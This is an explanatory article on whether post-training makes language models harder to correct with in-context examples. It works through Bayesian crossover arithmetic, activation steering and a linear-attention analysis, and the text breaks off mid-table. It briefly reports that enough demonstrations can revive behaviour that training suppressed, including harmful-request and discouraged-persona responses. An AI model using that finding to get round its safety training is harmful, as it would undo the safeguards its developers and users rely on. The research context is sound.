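# Does Post-Training Make Language Models Harder to Correct with In-Context Examples?

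## Correcting a model with examples and what post-training changes

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a model does something its operator does not want, the operator can correct it in two main ways. One is to train the model further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The other is to put examples of the right behaviour into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. Most models in public use have already gone through post-training, a round of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Some experiments suggest that post-training makes correction by example less effective, though it is less clear exactly what it weakens.

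Suppose a company uses a model to sort customer comments into positive and negative, and the model labels "Fantastic, my third cancelled flight this month" as positive. *Commander-GPT* (2025), a study of sarcasm detection, describes a similar mistake, in which a model read the post "the pa welcome center is hopping today" literally. It reports that models often give more weight to surface wording than to implied tone.

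To fix this, the company's engineer collects eight sarcastic comments and writes the label "negative" after each. The engineer can paste these pairs above every new comment the model has to label. That takes minutes, and deleting the pairs undoes it. The engineer can instead fine-tune the model, using software that adjusts the weights until "negative" becomes the more probable output after comments like these. The correction then holds with no examples in the prompt, but eight pairs would normally be far too few for fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task, and warned that a model tuned on narrow data can come to rely on accidental features of it.

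Retraining takes more effort than prompting but has some benefit. *SarcasmBench* (2024) tested eleven large language models on six sarcasm datasets and found that they did better with examples in the prompt than without, but that smaller classifiers trained on labelled sarcasm still beat them. Those large models are two years old, and the ranking may well have changed.

### What each stage of training rewards

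Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) for the openly documented model in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). As the model reads each document, it is scored on how much probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Nothing at this stage rewards answering a question. Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?". A base model, which has had no post-training, might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web.

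Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same prediction objective but changes the training text to prompts paired with good responses. The model learns to reproduce those responses, so after this stage it answers "Paris".

Preference training rewards a response for being better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

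The latest addition to post-training is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a program, and a fixed rule determines the reward, typically 1 if the final number matches the correct answer or the program passes its tests, and 0 if not. Style and tone don't affect the reward unless the rule tests for them.

Preference training deserves a closer look, because it shows how a mild preference in the data can become a strong habit in the model. Developers do not let the model chase reward without limit; they add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard solution to this trade-off:

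$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, r(x, y) is the reward for that response, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by only 0.1, the higher-reward response ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 10, and nearly 150 times as likely when β is 50. A slight majority among raters can therefore become near-certainty in the model. The formula describes the ideal optimum, which actual training only approximates, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. Anyone who later wants the less favoured response has to counteract this shift.

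Two things complicate every comparison between models with and without post-training. First, "post-training" covers a family of procedures, because developers combine these stages in different ways, and the leading laboratories do not publish their full recipes. Second, base models have changed. Before post-training, Olmo 3 goes through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, into which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction data and worked reasoning. A base model of this kind has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, much more than GPT-3 had been in 2020.

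### Why base models needed examples

In-context learning is a change in a model's outputs caused by material in its prompt, not by a change to its weights. The eight corrected comments are an attempt to produce such a change. A demonstration is an input paired with its desired output. Researchers call a test zero-shot if it includes no demonstrations and few-shot if it includes some.

Brown and colleagues made in-context learning the main way of using GPT-3, usually with as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100. Demonstrations mattered because a base model has no other reliable sign of what its user wants. One of their tests, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage. Without demonstrations, a text predictor cannot tell that the answer should be a single word that ends the sentence, so it spreads its probability over many sensible continuations. Several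 demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank layout raised accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%, but a single one lowered it to 72.5%, perhaps because the model needed several to recognise the pattern. In translation from Romanian into English, one demonstration raised the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 19.9 to 38.6, and further demonstrations added less than one point. The model must already have been able to translate Romanian, since it could not have learned the language from one sentence pair.

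Post-training removed most of the need for demonstrations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how GPT-3 was turned into InstructGPT through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Human raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had demonstrations in its prompt. Users could now ask for a task without demonstrating it. Demonstrations were still useful, but more for changing how the model did a task than for getting it to do the task at all.

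### Bringing out an ability or overriding an answer

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) call the older use "capability elicitation", because demonstrations bring out something the model can already do, as in the Romanian translations. They contrast this with tasks where the model has to use new information in the prompt to override its prior, which is the probability it gives to a task or behaviour before it sees any demonstration. Writing an email in the style of one particular person is one such task.

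The clearest example of demonstrations overriding a prior is a flipped-label experiment by Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. They took classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative, and reversed the labels in the demonstrations but not in the answer key for the test items. A model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would therefore score close to 0%, and a model that ignored them would score as well as usual. With 16 demonstrations per class, accuracy for text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it mostly followed the demonstrations. The GPT-3 models dropped to about the level of guessing and stayed there, which suggests that the demonstrations disrupted their usual answers but didn't get them to adopt the flipped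 labels.

Success with ordinary demonstrations is weak evidence of this second ability. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that performance barely dropped across twelve models. The demonstrations had helped mainly by showing which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how to format an answer. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished recognising a familiar task from learning a new mapping from inputs to labels. In their experiments, recognition did not improve with more demonstrations or larger models, while learning improved with both. This distinction differs slightly from the one between elicitation and overriding, because a mapping can be new to a model without conflicting with the model's existing tendencies.

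Examples cannot elicit a skill that a model lacks, and this failure is easy to mistake for a stubborn prior. *LittleLearner* (2026) trained a model on material restricted by school grade, then gave it worked examples of mathematics. Terse examples cut its average output from 352 characters to 99, so the model was responding to them. But on problems beyond fifth-grade level, its accuracy was 6.0% without examples, 5.9% with examples in ordinary prose and 1.6% with terse ones. The examples didn't help because the model lacked the skill, not because a prior was in the way.

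The sarcasm classifier could fit any of these cases. The model may detect sarcasm but treat "positive" as a question about the words used, in which case the eight demonstrations only clarify the task. Its training may have tied praise words so firmly to the positive label that the demonstrations have to overcome that link. Or it may be unable to detect this kind of sarcasm at all. All three would produce the same wrong label. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, proposes checking whether the gains are concentrated on inputs where the right answer contradicts what the model learned in training, as they should be if demonstrations override a prior. For the classifier, that would mean scoring sincere and sarcastic comments separately. An improvement on both would suggest that the demonstrations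 clarified the task or format, while an improvement mostly on the sarcastic ones would suggest that they overcame a prior.

### Demonstrations, instructions and stated facts

Besides giving demonstrations, the engineer could correct the model by putting an explicit instruction in the prompt, such as "Label sarcastic praise as negative." The prompt could also state a fact, for example that the airline cancelled every flight that day, and leave the model to work out what follows. Researchers have studied all three methods, and the results often appear side by side as if they measured one ability.

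An instruction states the rule, while demonstrations leave the model to infer it from examples. A stated fact usually bears on a particular answer, and difficulty arises when it contradicts something the model learned in training, such as the name of a company's former chief executive. Parts of a prompt can also contradict each other. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) cites work by Camassa and Shiller in which models stopped following an explicit instruction after repeated demonstrations that contradicted it. Standard capability benchmarks did not predict well which models would do so.

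There is also some evidence from inside the models. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked for the heads that contribute most to a task, once using demonstrations and once using a written instruction, and kept the top 20 each time. Only 7 heads appeared on both lists in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and only 4 in one with 8 billion. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO made the internal signal extracted from instructions more effective, but post-training did not appear to change the heads that respond to demonstrations. The tasks were simple and the models small, and the authors note that their method could have missed a shared mechanism. Still, post-training could quite possibly change how a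 model responds to instructions while leaving its response to demonstrations roughly the same.

For this reason, studies of instructions and stated facts are only indirect evidence about demonstrations. For example, Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a disagreement over cultural values and found that the models became harder to steer to the other side. But they steered with a written instruction, so we can't tell from their result whether demonstrations would have worked better or worse.

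### What "harder to correct" can mean

In-context correctability here means how far a model moves from an unwanted behaviour to the demonstrated one on new inputs, and how many demonstrations this takes. The question is whether a post-trained model is less correctable than its base model, given the same unwanted behaviour and the same demonstrations. In practice, it can be hard to find the same unwanted behaviour in both models, because post-training changes which mistakes a model makes.

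A model can be harder to correct because it needs more demonstrations, say forty sarcastic comments instead of eight. The correction still works, but it takes more space in the prompt and more of the engineer's time. Worse, no number of demonstrations may be enough. This is difficult to establish because any experiment tests a limited number. The GPT-3 models that stayed at chance accuracy had seen 16 demonstrations per class, so we don't know how they would have done with 200.

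The correction may also fail to carry over to inputs unlike the demonstrations. The classifier might label further complaints about cancelled flights correctly but still misread sarcastic hotel reviews. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model applies the rule behind a set of demonstrations or copies the answer of a nearby one. About a third of the 17 models tested leaned towards copying. Such a model can look corrected as long as the test items resemble the demonstrations.

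Sometimes a correction fails because the demonstrations fit more than one rule. If all eight comments begin with "Fantastic", they fit both "sarcastic praise is negative" and "comments containing 'fantastic' are negative". *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared sets of demonstrations that fit several rules with sets of the same size that fit only one. The unambiguous sets gave higher accuracy on both tasks tested. The gap generally widened as the number of demonstrations grew, so adding more ambiguous examples is a poor way to fix the problem.

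A finding that post-trained models need more demonstrations could have two explanations. Post-training might make a model worse at learning from examples in general. It would then also do badly with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for negative reviews and "bar" for positive ones, which don't conflict with an answer it already tends to give. Or the model might learn from examples as well as before, and be harder to correct only when they do conflict with such an answer. Wei and colleagues tested foo/bar labels as well as flipped ones largely to distinguish these explanations. Sorensen and colleagues compared released models and found that post-training mostly preserved elicitation but often made models harder to steer away from their priors.

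## Theory: a stronger prior or less learning from each example

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability as evidence comes in, represents these two explanations as separate numbers. Suppose the sarcasm classifier can follow either behaviour A, which labels comments by their surface wording, or behaviour B, the demonstrated one, which labels sarcastic praise as negative. The model starts with some prior probability for B. Each demonstration counts as evidence for B, because the label "negative" after "Fantastic, my third cancelled flight this month" is likely under B and unlikely under A.

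### The crossover point

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of B divided by the probability of A. A prior of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by one ratio for every demonstration: how probable the demonstration is under B, divided by how probable it is under A. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log\frac{P(B\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\log\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid B)}{P(x_i\mid A)}$$

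The left side is the log posterior odds, the model's leaning after n demonstrations. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, and the sum is the evidence. If every demonstration contributes the same amount e, the right side becomes L₀ + ne, where L₀ is the log prior odds and is negative whenever the model favours A. B becomes the more probable behaviour once this total passes zero. The crossover point is therefore

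$$n^{*}=\frac{-L_0}{e}$$

rounded up to a whole number of demonstrations.

Suppose a base model has a prior of 0.2 for B, and each demonstration triples the odds of B. The first demonstration raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.75 and the second raises them to 2.25, so two are enough to make B more likely than not. Now suppose post-training lowers the prior to 0.001, but each demonstration still triples the odds. The odds start at 1 to 999, so the model needs seven demonstrations, because six multiply the odds by only 729 and seven multiply them by 2,187. If post-training also weakens the demonstrations, so that each multiplies the odds by only 1.2, the model needs 38. If the factor falls to 1, the demonstrations provide no evidence, and no number of them will correct the model.

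The engineer's eight comments would correct the first of these models easily and the second narrowly. After eight comments, the model that needs 38 would give B a probability of only 0.4%.

| Prior for B | Factor per demonstration | Demonstrations to pass 50% | Demonstrations to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 | 24 |
| 0.001 | 1.2 | 38 | 55 |
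| 0.2 or 0.001 | 1 | never | never |

Lowering the prior on B adds a fixed number of demonstrations, five in this example, whether the engineer wants B to be merely more likely than A or 95% certain. Weakening the evidence from each demonstration multiplies the number needed, here by about six before rounding. If B only has to be more likely than A, the engineer might hardly notice which problem the model has, because a lower prior requires seven demonstrations and weaker evidence requires eight. For 95% certainty, they require nine and 24.

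The crossover point alone therefore can't show whether a model has a low prior on behaviour B or learns less from each demonstration. The model with the low prior almost never shows B without demonstrations and then changes quickly, while the model that learns less from each one shows B a fifth of the time from the start and improves slowly. Distinguishing them requires the whole curve, including the result with no demonstrations.

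Demonstrations that fit two rules equally well, like the eight comments that all begin with "Fantastic", have a factor of exactly 1 between those rules, even in a model that post-training has not harmed. The formula also treats demonstrations as independent, but eight near-copies of one comment are not, so they should move the odds less than eight different comments.

The usual argument that language models do something like Bayesian updating, though nobody programmed them to, goes back to Xie and colleagues. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the rest of a document, and it predicts better if it can infer from the opening what kind of document it is. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) tested the idea on sequences of biased coin flips, where the correct update is easy to calculate. The models often began with poor priors, but once they had seen some flips, their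 predictions moved roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the remaining error came from the priors. A written statement of the coin's bias tended to have little effect on the predictions, which depended on the flips instead. Coin flips are far simpler than sarcasm, but the result at least makes it reasonable to treat the prior and the updating separately.

### Fitting the two terms separately

To find out which term post-training changes, researchers need a formula that they can fit to a model's actual outputs. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning*, derived one. It gives the probability that the model assigns to the correct next answer after n demonstrations:

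$$p_n=\frac{\sum_m \rho_m\,P_m^{\,Kn+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m\,P_m^{\,Kn}}$$

The sums run over the tasks the model might be facing. For each task m, ρ_m is the prior, and P_m is the per-example term, the probability of the demonstrated answer if m were the right task. K is the efficiency of learning. Arora and colleagues added it because demonstrations differ in length and informativeness, so one demonstration may not count as exactly one update. With K at 0.5, two demonstrations count as one update.

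With no demonstrations, the formula reduces to an average of the P values weighted by the priors. As demonstrations accumulate, the task that predicts them best comes to dominate, and p_n settles at that task's own P. When there are only two tasks, A and B, the log-odds of B after n demonstrations are

$$\log\frac{\rho_B}{\rho_A}+n\,K\log\frac{P_B}{P_A}$$

This is the earlier sum with e equal to K log(P_B/P_A). The evidence per example, e, therefore depends on the efficiency K and on how much better B predicts the demonstrations than A does. K can fall without changing e if the ratio P_B/P_A has grown enough to compensate.

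Arora and colleagues first tested the law on artificial data, where they knew the true priors. They built five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. Each training document came from one of the five, chosen with equal probability. They used these documents to train small GPT-2-style networks from scratch, ranging from 8 million to 114 million parameters. Each test prompt was a series of short sequences from a single process, and the network had to predict the last symbol of the next sequence. Networks with one or two layers never learned to use the earlier sequences, so the comparisons start at three layers.

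Before any fine-tuning, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal across the five processes, as they should be. Efficiency generally rose with network depth and demonstration length. Both results suggest that, at least in this setting, the fitted terms measure what their names suggest.

Supervised fine-tuning then used sequences from only one process, with between 1% and 100% as many examples as in pretraining. If this stage changed only the prior, the network would assign lower probability to the other four processes at the start of a prompt, but would predict them as well as before once it had seen enough demonstrations. This is roughly what happened with smaller amounts of fine-tuning. The prior stayed near its old value until the amount of data passed a threshold, then jumped to favour the process used in fine-tuning. Larger networks needed more data before the jump.

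The per-example probabilities changed too, although more slowly in larger networks. After enough fine-tuning, the networks predicted the disfavoured processes worse even with many demonstrations, because p_n levelled off at a lower value. At that point the network has lost what it had learned about the task, and a longer prompt won't restore it.

The effect of model size is probably smaller than it first appeared. The original experiments trained every network for the same number of steps. In the 2025 revision, Arora and colleagues reported that this left the smaller networks badly undertrained and exaggerated the effect of scale in the fine-tuning experiments.

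DPO did more damage with less data. Each training pair contained a preferred sequence from the favoured process and a rejected one from another process, and the number of pairs ranged from 0.1% to 10% of the number of pretraining examples. Very few pairs were enough to suppress the other four processes so strongly that demonstrations could not recover them. With more pairs, the favoured process also became less probable, and the learning curve collapsed so that none of the formulas fitted it. DPO rewards only the gap between the preferred and rejected sequences, so both can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further.

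These tests were harsher than commercial post-training. A company would not train an assistant on only one task out of five, and it would normally apply DPO after supervised fine-tuning, whereas Arora and colleagues applied it directly to the pretrained networks. The experiments show that post-training can damage either term and that the amount and method of training matter, but they do not show how a commercial recipe would affect either term.

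### Llama before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Base with its instruction-tuned version, Instruct, on judging factual claims, answering logic questions, answering three personality questionnaires in an undesirable character, and responding to a set of harmful requests. The fitted prior for the undesirable behaviours was lower in Instruct, but with enough demonstrations the fitted posterior approached certainty in both models. They concluded that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge". If so, the tuned model needs more demonstrations, but each one has as much effect as before tuning. The same pattern implies that enough examples can also revive behaviour that training suppressed.

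Some of the raw results fit this reading. Instruct generally did better than Base with demonstrations in the prompt, except on the harmful requests, and Base got worse when given many demonstrations. These results show no sign of a general loss of in-context learning.

The fitted efficiency K was lower in Instruct on four of the six tasks: the factual claims and all three questionnaires. On the narcissism questionnaire it fell about fourfold, from 0.109 to 0.026. It rose on the logic questions and the harmful requests. K measures only part of learning. Taken alone, it would suggest that post-training weakened learning on the questionnaires, where it also lowered the prior.

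A lower K does not by itself show that the model learns less from each example, because the evidence also depends on how probable the right answer is under the right task and under the rival task. On the questionnaires, its probability under the right task rose from around 0.6 in Base to nearly 1 in Instruct, which increases the evidence. Arora and colleagues do not tabulate its probability under the rival task. On the Machiavellianism questionnaire, K fell from 0.160 to 0.067. If the rival probability in Base was 0.4, the evidence per example was about 0.07. In Instruct, a rival probability of 0.35 would leave the evidence unchanged, 0.1 would double it, and 0.6 would halve it.

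The fit cannot easily settle the matter either. As demonstrations accumulate, the model's output converges on the right task and provides little information about the rival task. Arora and colleagues themselves warn that the terms for the rival task can take arbitrary values. So the claim that post-training did not reduce learning from each example rests partly on a quantity that the curve barely constrains.

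A more general doubt is whether the Bayesian law's terms should be read literally, because curves without priors can fit as well. Arora and colleagues fitted three such curves, including a logistic curve in the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the logistic curve and the best Bayesian version both had an average error of 0.160, as a fraction of the average probability. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law did forecast better on the artificial data. When the researchers fitted only the first tenth of each curve and predicted the rest, its best version had an error of 0.047, against about 0.066 for the rivals. This makes the law useful for prediction, but a curve can forecast well even if its terms don't correspond to anything inside the model.

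The before-and-after comparison also covers only one pair of models, both small and from 2024. In that pair, post-training plausibly lowered the prior and left learning from each example intact. Showing that post-training does this in general would require more pairs and direct estimates of the evidence.

### Diminishing returns and the S-shaped response

In all these calculations, the tenth demonstration adds as much evidence as the first. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* used an arithmetic task in which each demonstration carried a known amount of evidence, and found that the total grew in proportion to the number of demonstrations, both in exact calculations and in small trained networks. In large language models, later demonstrations seem to add less.

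Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built this into their formula for the log-odds of a demonstrated behaviour:

$$\log o = b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+a\,m$$

N is the number of demonstrations and b is the log prior odds. The strength of the evidence is γ, and α sets how fast the returns diminish, with α = 0 giving the straight line of the simple model. The last term describes activation steering, a technique in which a researcher adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards a behaviour. There, m is the size of the push and a is its effect per unit. Since steering adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains, Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change of prior. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point:

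$$N^{*}=\left[\frac{-(b+am)}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Converting log-odds to probabilities produces an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, steeply around 50%, and then flattens again. In the earlier example, with a prior of 0.001 and a factor of 3, the probability of B is 0.9% after two demonstrations, 7.5% after four, 42% after six, 87% after eight and 95% after nine. The first four demonstrations seem to have almost no effect, even though each one triples the odds. A flat result with a few demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped learning from them.

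Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model answered yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement. Each demonstration paired a question of this kind with the answer that one of five personas would give, all of them personas that post-training discourages, such as a moral nihilist. They varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 128 and the steering from strongly against the persona to strongly towards it, and averaged each result over 100 random sets of demonstrations. For each persona, they then fitted the four constants to the results from some steering strengths and used them to predict the results for the others.

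The predicted probabilities correlated with the observed ones at r = 0.98, and the predicted crossover points at r = 0.97. On two other models of similar size, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the correlations for crossover points were 0.91 and 0.97. The formula also predicted probabilities well (r = 0.96) on a sentiment task with rotated labels, in which the model had to swap the ordinary meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The model needed many more demonstrations for this task than for the personas.

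The 0.97 measures how well the formula predicts crossover points at different steering strengths in models that had all been through post-training. The experiment shows that a constant shift in the log-odds moves the crossover point by a predictable amount. But Bigelow and colleagues tested no base models, so they did not check whether post-training acts on the log-odds as steering does. They also picked tasks on which they expected the models to reach nearly 100% within 128 demonstrations. That suits a study of the curve's shape, but it leaves out the behaviours that matter most for correctability, those that no practical number of demonstrations can change.

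The narcissism persona had a later crossover than the others and also responded less to steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that its demonstrations carry a weaker signal. If so, a low prior would not be the only cause of the later crossover, because the model would also learn less from each example.

Diminishing returns also make it harder to tell a lower prior from less learning per example. If the first demonstration triples the odds, as in the original example, and α is 0.5 (an illustrative value), the crossover at a prior of 0.2 still comes after two demonstrations. At a prior of 0.001, it comes after 40 instead of 7. In the simple model, reaching a number that large required lowering the factor to 1.2. So a lower prior alone could explain a large increase in the number of demonstrations needed, if returns diminish quickly enough.

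The same effect may explain some of the low efficiencies in Llama Instruct. Arora and colleagues' law assumes a straight line. If returns actually diminish, a model with a lower prior reaches its crossover later, when each further demonstration adds less. A straight line fitted there would have a shallower slope, so the estimated efficiency K could be lower even if the model learns from examples exactly as before. Checking this would require fitting a formula with diminishing returns to both versions of the model.

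### Why training might spare the evidence, and why it might not

The mathematics of preference training gives some reason to expect a lower prior with the evidence intact. Written as log-odds for two responses A and B to a prompt x, the solution that Dierking and colleagues describe becomes

$$\log\frac{\pi^{\star}(B\mid x)}{\pi^{\star}(A\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(A\mid x)}+\beta\,\big[r(x,B)-r(x,A)\big]$$

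If the reward gap between A and B doesn't depend on the demonstrations in the prompt, the last term is a constant. Training then changes the prior but not how much the model learns from each demonstration. With β at 50, a reward gap of 0.11 is enough to cut a prior from 0.2 to 0.001.

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version. If two prompts earn the same expected rewards, for example one with demonstrations and one without, training does not change the difference between them in the log-odds of any two answers. In this example, that difference is the evidence the demonstrations supply.

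The result depends on two conditions. First, the reward must not depend on the demonstrations. This may not hold if raters see the demonstrations and mark down answers that follow an odd pattern. The reward gap then changes with the prompt, and training can directly weaken the evidence from the demonstrations. Second, training must keep the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Li and colleagues note that most current reinforcement learning recipes set this penalty to zero.

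Supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty. Ideally, it produces a model that chooses answers as the writer of the training responses did, regardless of what the base model would have preferred. If the writer ignored some feature of the prompt, nothing in the objective keeps the model responsive to it.

Li and colleagues tested this on small networks reading sequences from a hidden Markov process whose state had two parts, only one of which affected the reward. Several answers earned the same reward, and the untuned network's choice among them depended on the second part. After supervised fine-tuning on responses that ignored the second part, a simple classifier could still recover its visible portion from the network's activations at 98% of the original level, but the network's decisions responded to it only 15% as strongly as before. Reinforcement learning with the penalty reached the same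 reward, and the network's decisions still responded to the second part as strongly as before training.

If the same thing happened to demonstrations, a model could encode what they show but hardly act on it, which would put the factor per demonstration close to 1. Li and colleagues did not test this, since the ignored part of their state was a background variable rather than a set of corrected examples.

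Removing the penalty had opposite effects in different networks. Small networks gave one fixed answer within each group of equally rewarded answers, regardless of what they had read. Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters instead exaggerated their existing preferences, with log-odds ten to twenty times larger. A uniform exaggeration would multiply the prior and the evidence by the same factor, so the crossover point would stay the same and the switch would be more abrupt. Li and colleagues have no explanation for the difference between the two kinds of network.

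Released models give some evidence that post-training can do more than add a constant to every log-odds. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. He separated response bias, a tendency towards one answer, from sensitivity, the ability to rank AI texts as more AI-like than human ones. Adding a constant would change the bias but not the ranking, yet post-training lowered sensitivity by an average of 0.34 on a scale where zero is chance. On another task, judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training improved the answers of several base models, so the direction of the change depends on the task.

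Laubrock also varied a sentence in the prompt that gave the share of AI texts as 20% or 80%. An ideal reasoner would shift its log-odds by 2.77 between the two versions. The base models shifted less, and most of the post-trained models shifted more. Post-training therefore changed how much weight the models gave to information in the prompt, in this case making most of them more responsive. Neither this result nor the sensitivity result directly measures correctability with in-context examples, because the first tests a stated percentage and the second tests evidence in the text being judged. The two models with checkpoints from every stage lost sensitivity during supervised fine-tuning, which the guarantee in Li and colleagues' theorem does not cover.

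## Theory: how fine-tuning can stop attention from using examples

The Bayesian account can describe a model that gets little evidence from each demonstration, but it doesn't explain how fine-tuning might produce one. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) shows one way this could happen, using a model small enough to solve exactly for its best weights before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning all the weights on one task, with no demonstrations in the training prompts, stops this model from comparing new inputs with demonstrations. Demonstrations of a different rule then still change its predictions, but the model no longer learns the rule from them.

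### Attention as a weighted average

Each input x is a list of d numbers. The output y is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise. The weights form the task vector θ, which is the rule the model has to infer. If θ is (2, −1), the input (3, 1) gives 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 before noise. Under the opposite rule, −θ, it gives −5.

The prompt is a matrix. Each demonstration is one column, which contains the number 1, the input and the output. The last column has a 0 in place of the output and holds the query, the new input whose output the model has to predict.

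Attention produces the prediction by averaging over the columns. The query-key matrix compares each column with the query and so sets that column's weight in the average. The value matrix determines what content each column contributes. Without the terms that are zero in every solution below, the prediction after n demonstrations is

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\big(v\cdot x_i+u\,y_i\big)\big(q+x_i\cdot Mx\big)$$

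The first bracket is the content, and v and u are parts of the value matrix. The second bracket is the weight, and M and q are parts of the query-key matrix. M compares a column's input with the query x, while q gives every column the same weight. The sum includes the query's own column, where y is 0.

This is a weighted average only in a loose sense, because the weights can be negative and need not add up to one. Ordinary transformers use a function called softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Linear attention omits softmax, which makes an exact solution possible.

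Lee and colleagues measure error as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual outputs. The figures below use the values from their small experiments, with five numbers per input (d = 5), a noise variance σ² of 0.1 and a signal s (the variance of the output before noise) of 1. A model that applies the true rule exactly has an error of 0.1 because the noise is unpredictable, while one that always predicts zero has an error of 1.1.

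### Four training regimes

In pretraining, each prompt has its own random task vector, so the model can only do well by inferring the rule from the demonstrations. With long training prompts, the best solution has v = 0, u = 1 and q = 0. If the input components are independent and have variance 1, M then weights each demonstration's output by the dot product of its input and the query. The weight is positive if the two point the same way and negative if they point opposite ways. Averaging these weighted outputs over many demonstrations gives θ · x, the right answer.

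Without demonstrations, the only column is the query's own, whose output entry is 0, so the pretrained model predicts zero and its error is 1.1. With unlimited demonstrations, the error falls to 0.1. Because an average over a few columns is noisy, the error is higher with one to four demonstrations than with none, and it first drops below 1.1 with five.

The second regime fine-tunes all the attention weights on one target task, θ₀, using prompts without demonstrations. The best solution is now v = θ₀, u = 1, q = 1 and M = 0 (v can be scaled up if q is scaled down to match). The value matrix stores the rule itself, and the model predicts θ₀ · x exactly, for an error of 0.1. Adding demonstrations then raises the error, which reaches 1.1 with unlimited demonstrations, even if they all follow the rule the model was fine-tuned on.

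M has to become zero because it causes errors when the prompt has no demonstrations. The query is then compared with itself, which multiplies the answer by the query's squared length. That factor averages five here but varies from input to input, so a model with a nonzero M can't predict the target task perfectly. Setting M to zero removes the error, and the training loss doesn't penalize this because the training prompts contain no demonstrations. The model loses its ability to use demonstrations as a side effect of fitting the target task more closely.

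Lee and colleagues therefore try freezing the query-key matrix and fine-tuning only the value matrix. The best v is now θ₀/(d + 4), or a ninth of θ₀. Comparing the query with itself still distorts the zero-shot answer, so the zero-shot error is 0.32 instead of 0.1. (A figure caption gives 3.1, but the formula beside it gives 0.32.) But with unlimited demonstrations, the error falls to 0.11 on any task. The model computes the demonstrated rule almost as it did before fine-tuning and adds a ninth of the old rule.

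The zero-shot loss does not determine u, because u multiplies an output entry that is 0 without demonstrations. The 0.11 was calculated with u kept at its pretrained value of 1. The fourth regime adds a few-shot loss, which also trains the value matrix on prompts with demonstrations of the target task. With many demonstrations, the best u for that task is 8/9. The model takes eight ninths of its answer from the demonstrations and one ninth from its weights, and on the target task these add up to exactly the right answer.

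| Training | Target task, zero-shot | Target task, unlimited demonstrations | Opposite task, zero-shot | Opposite task, unlimited demonstrations |
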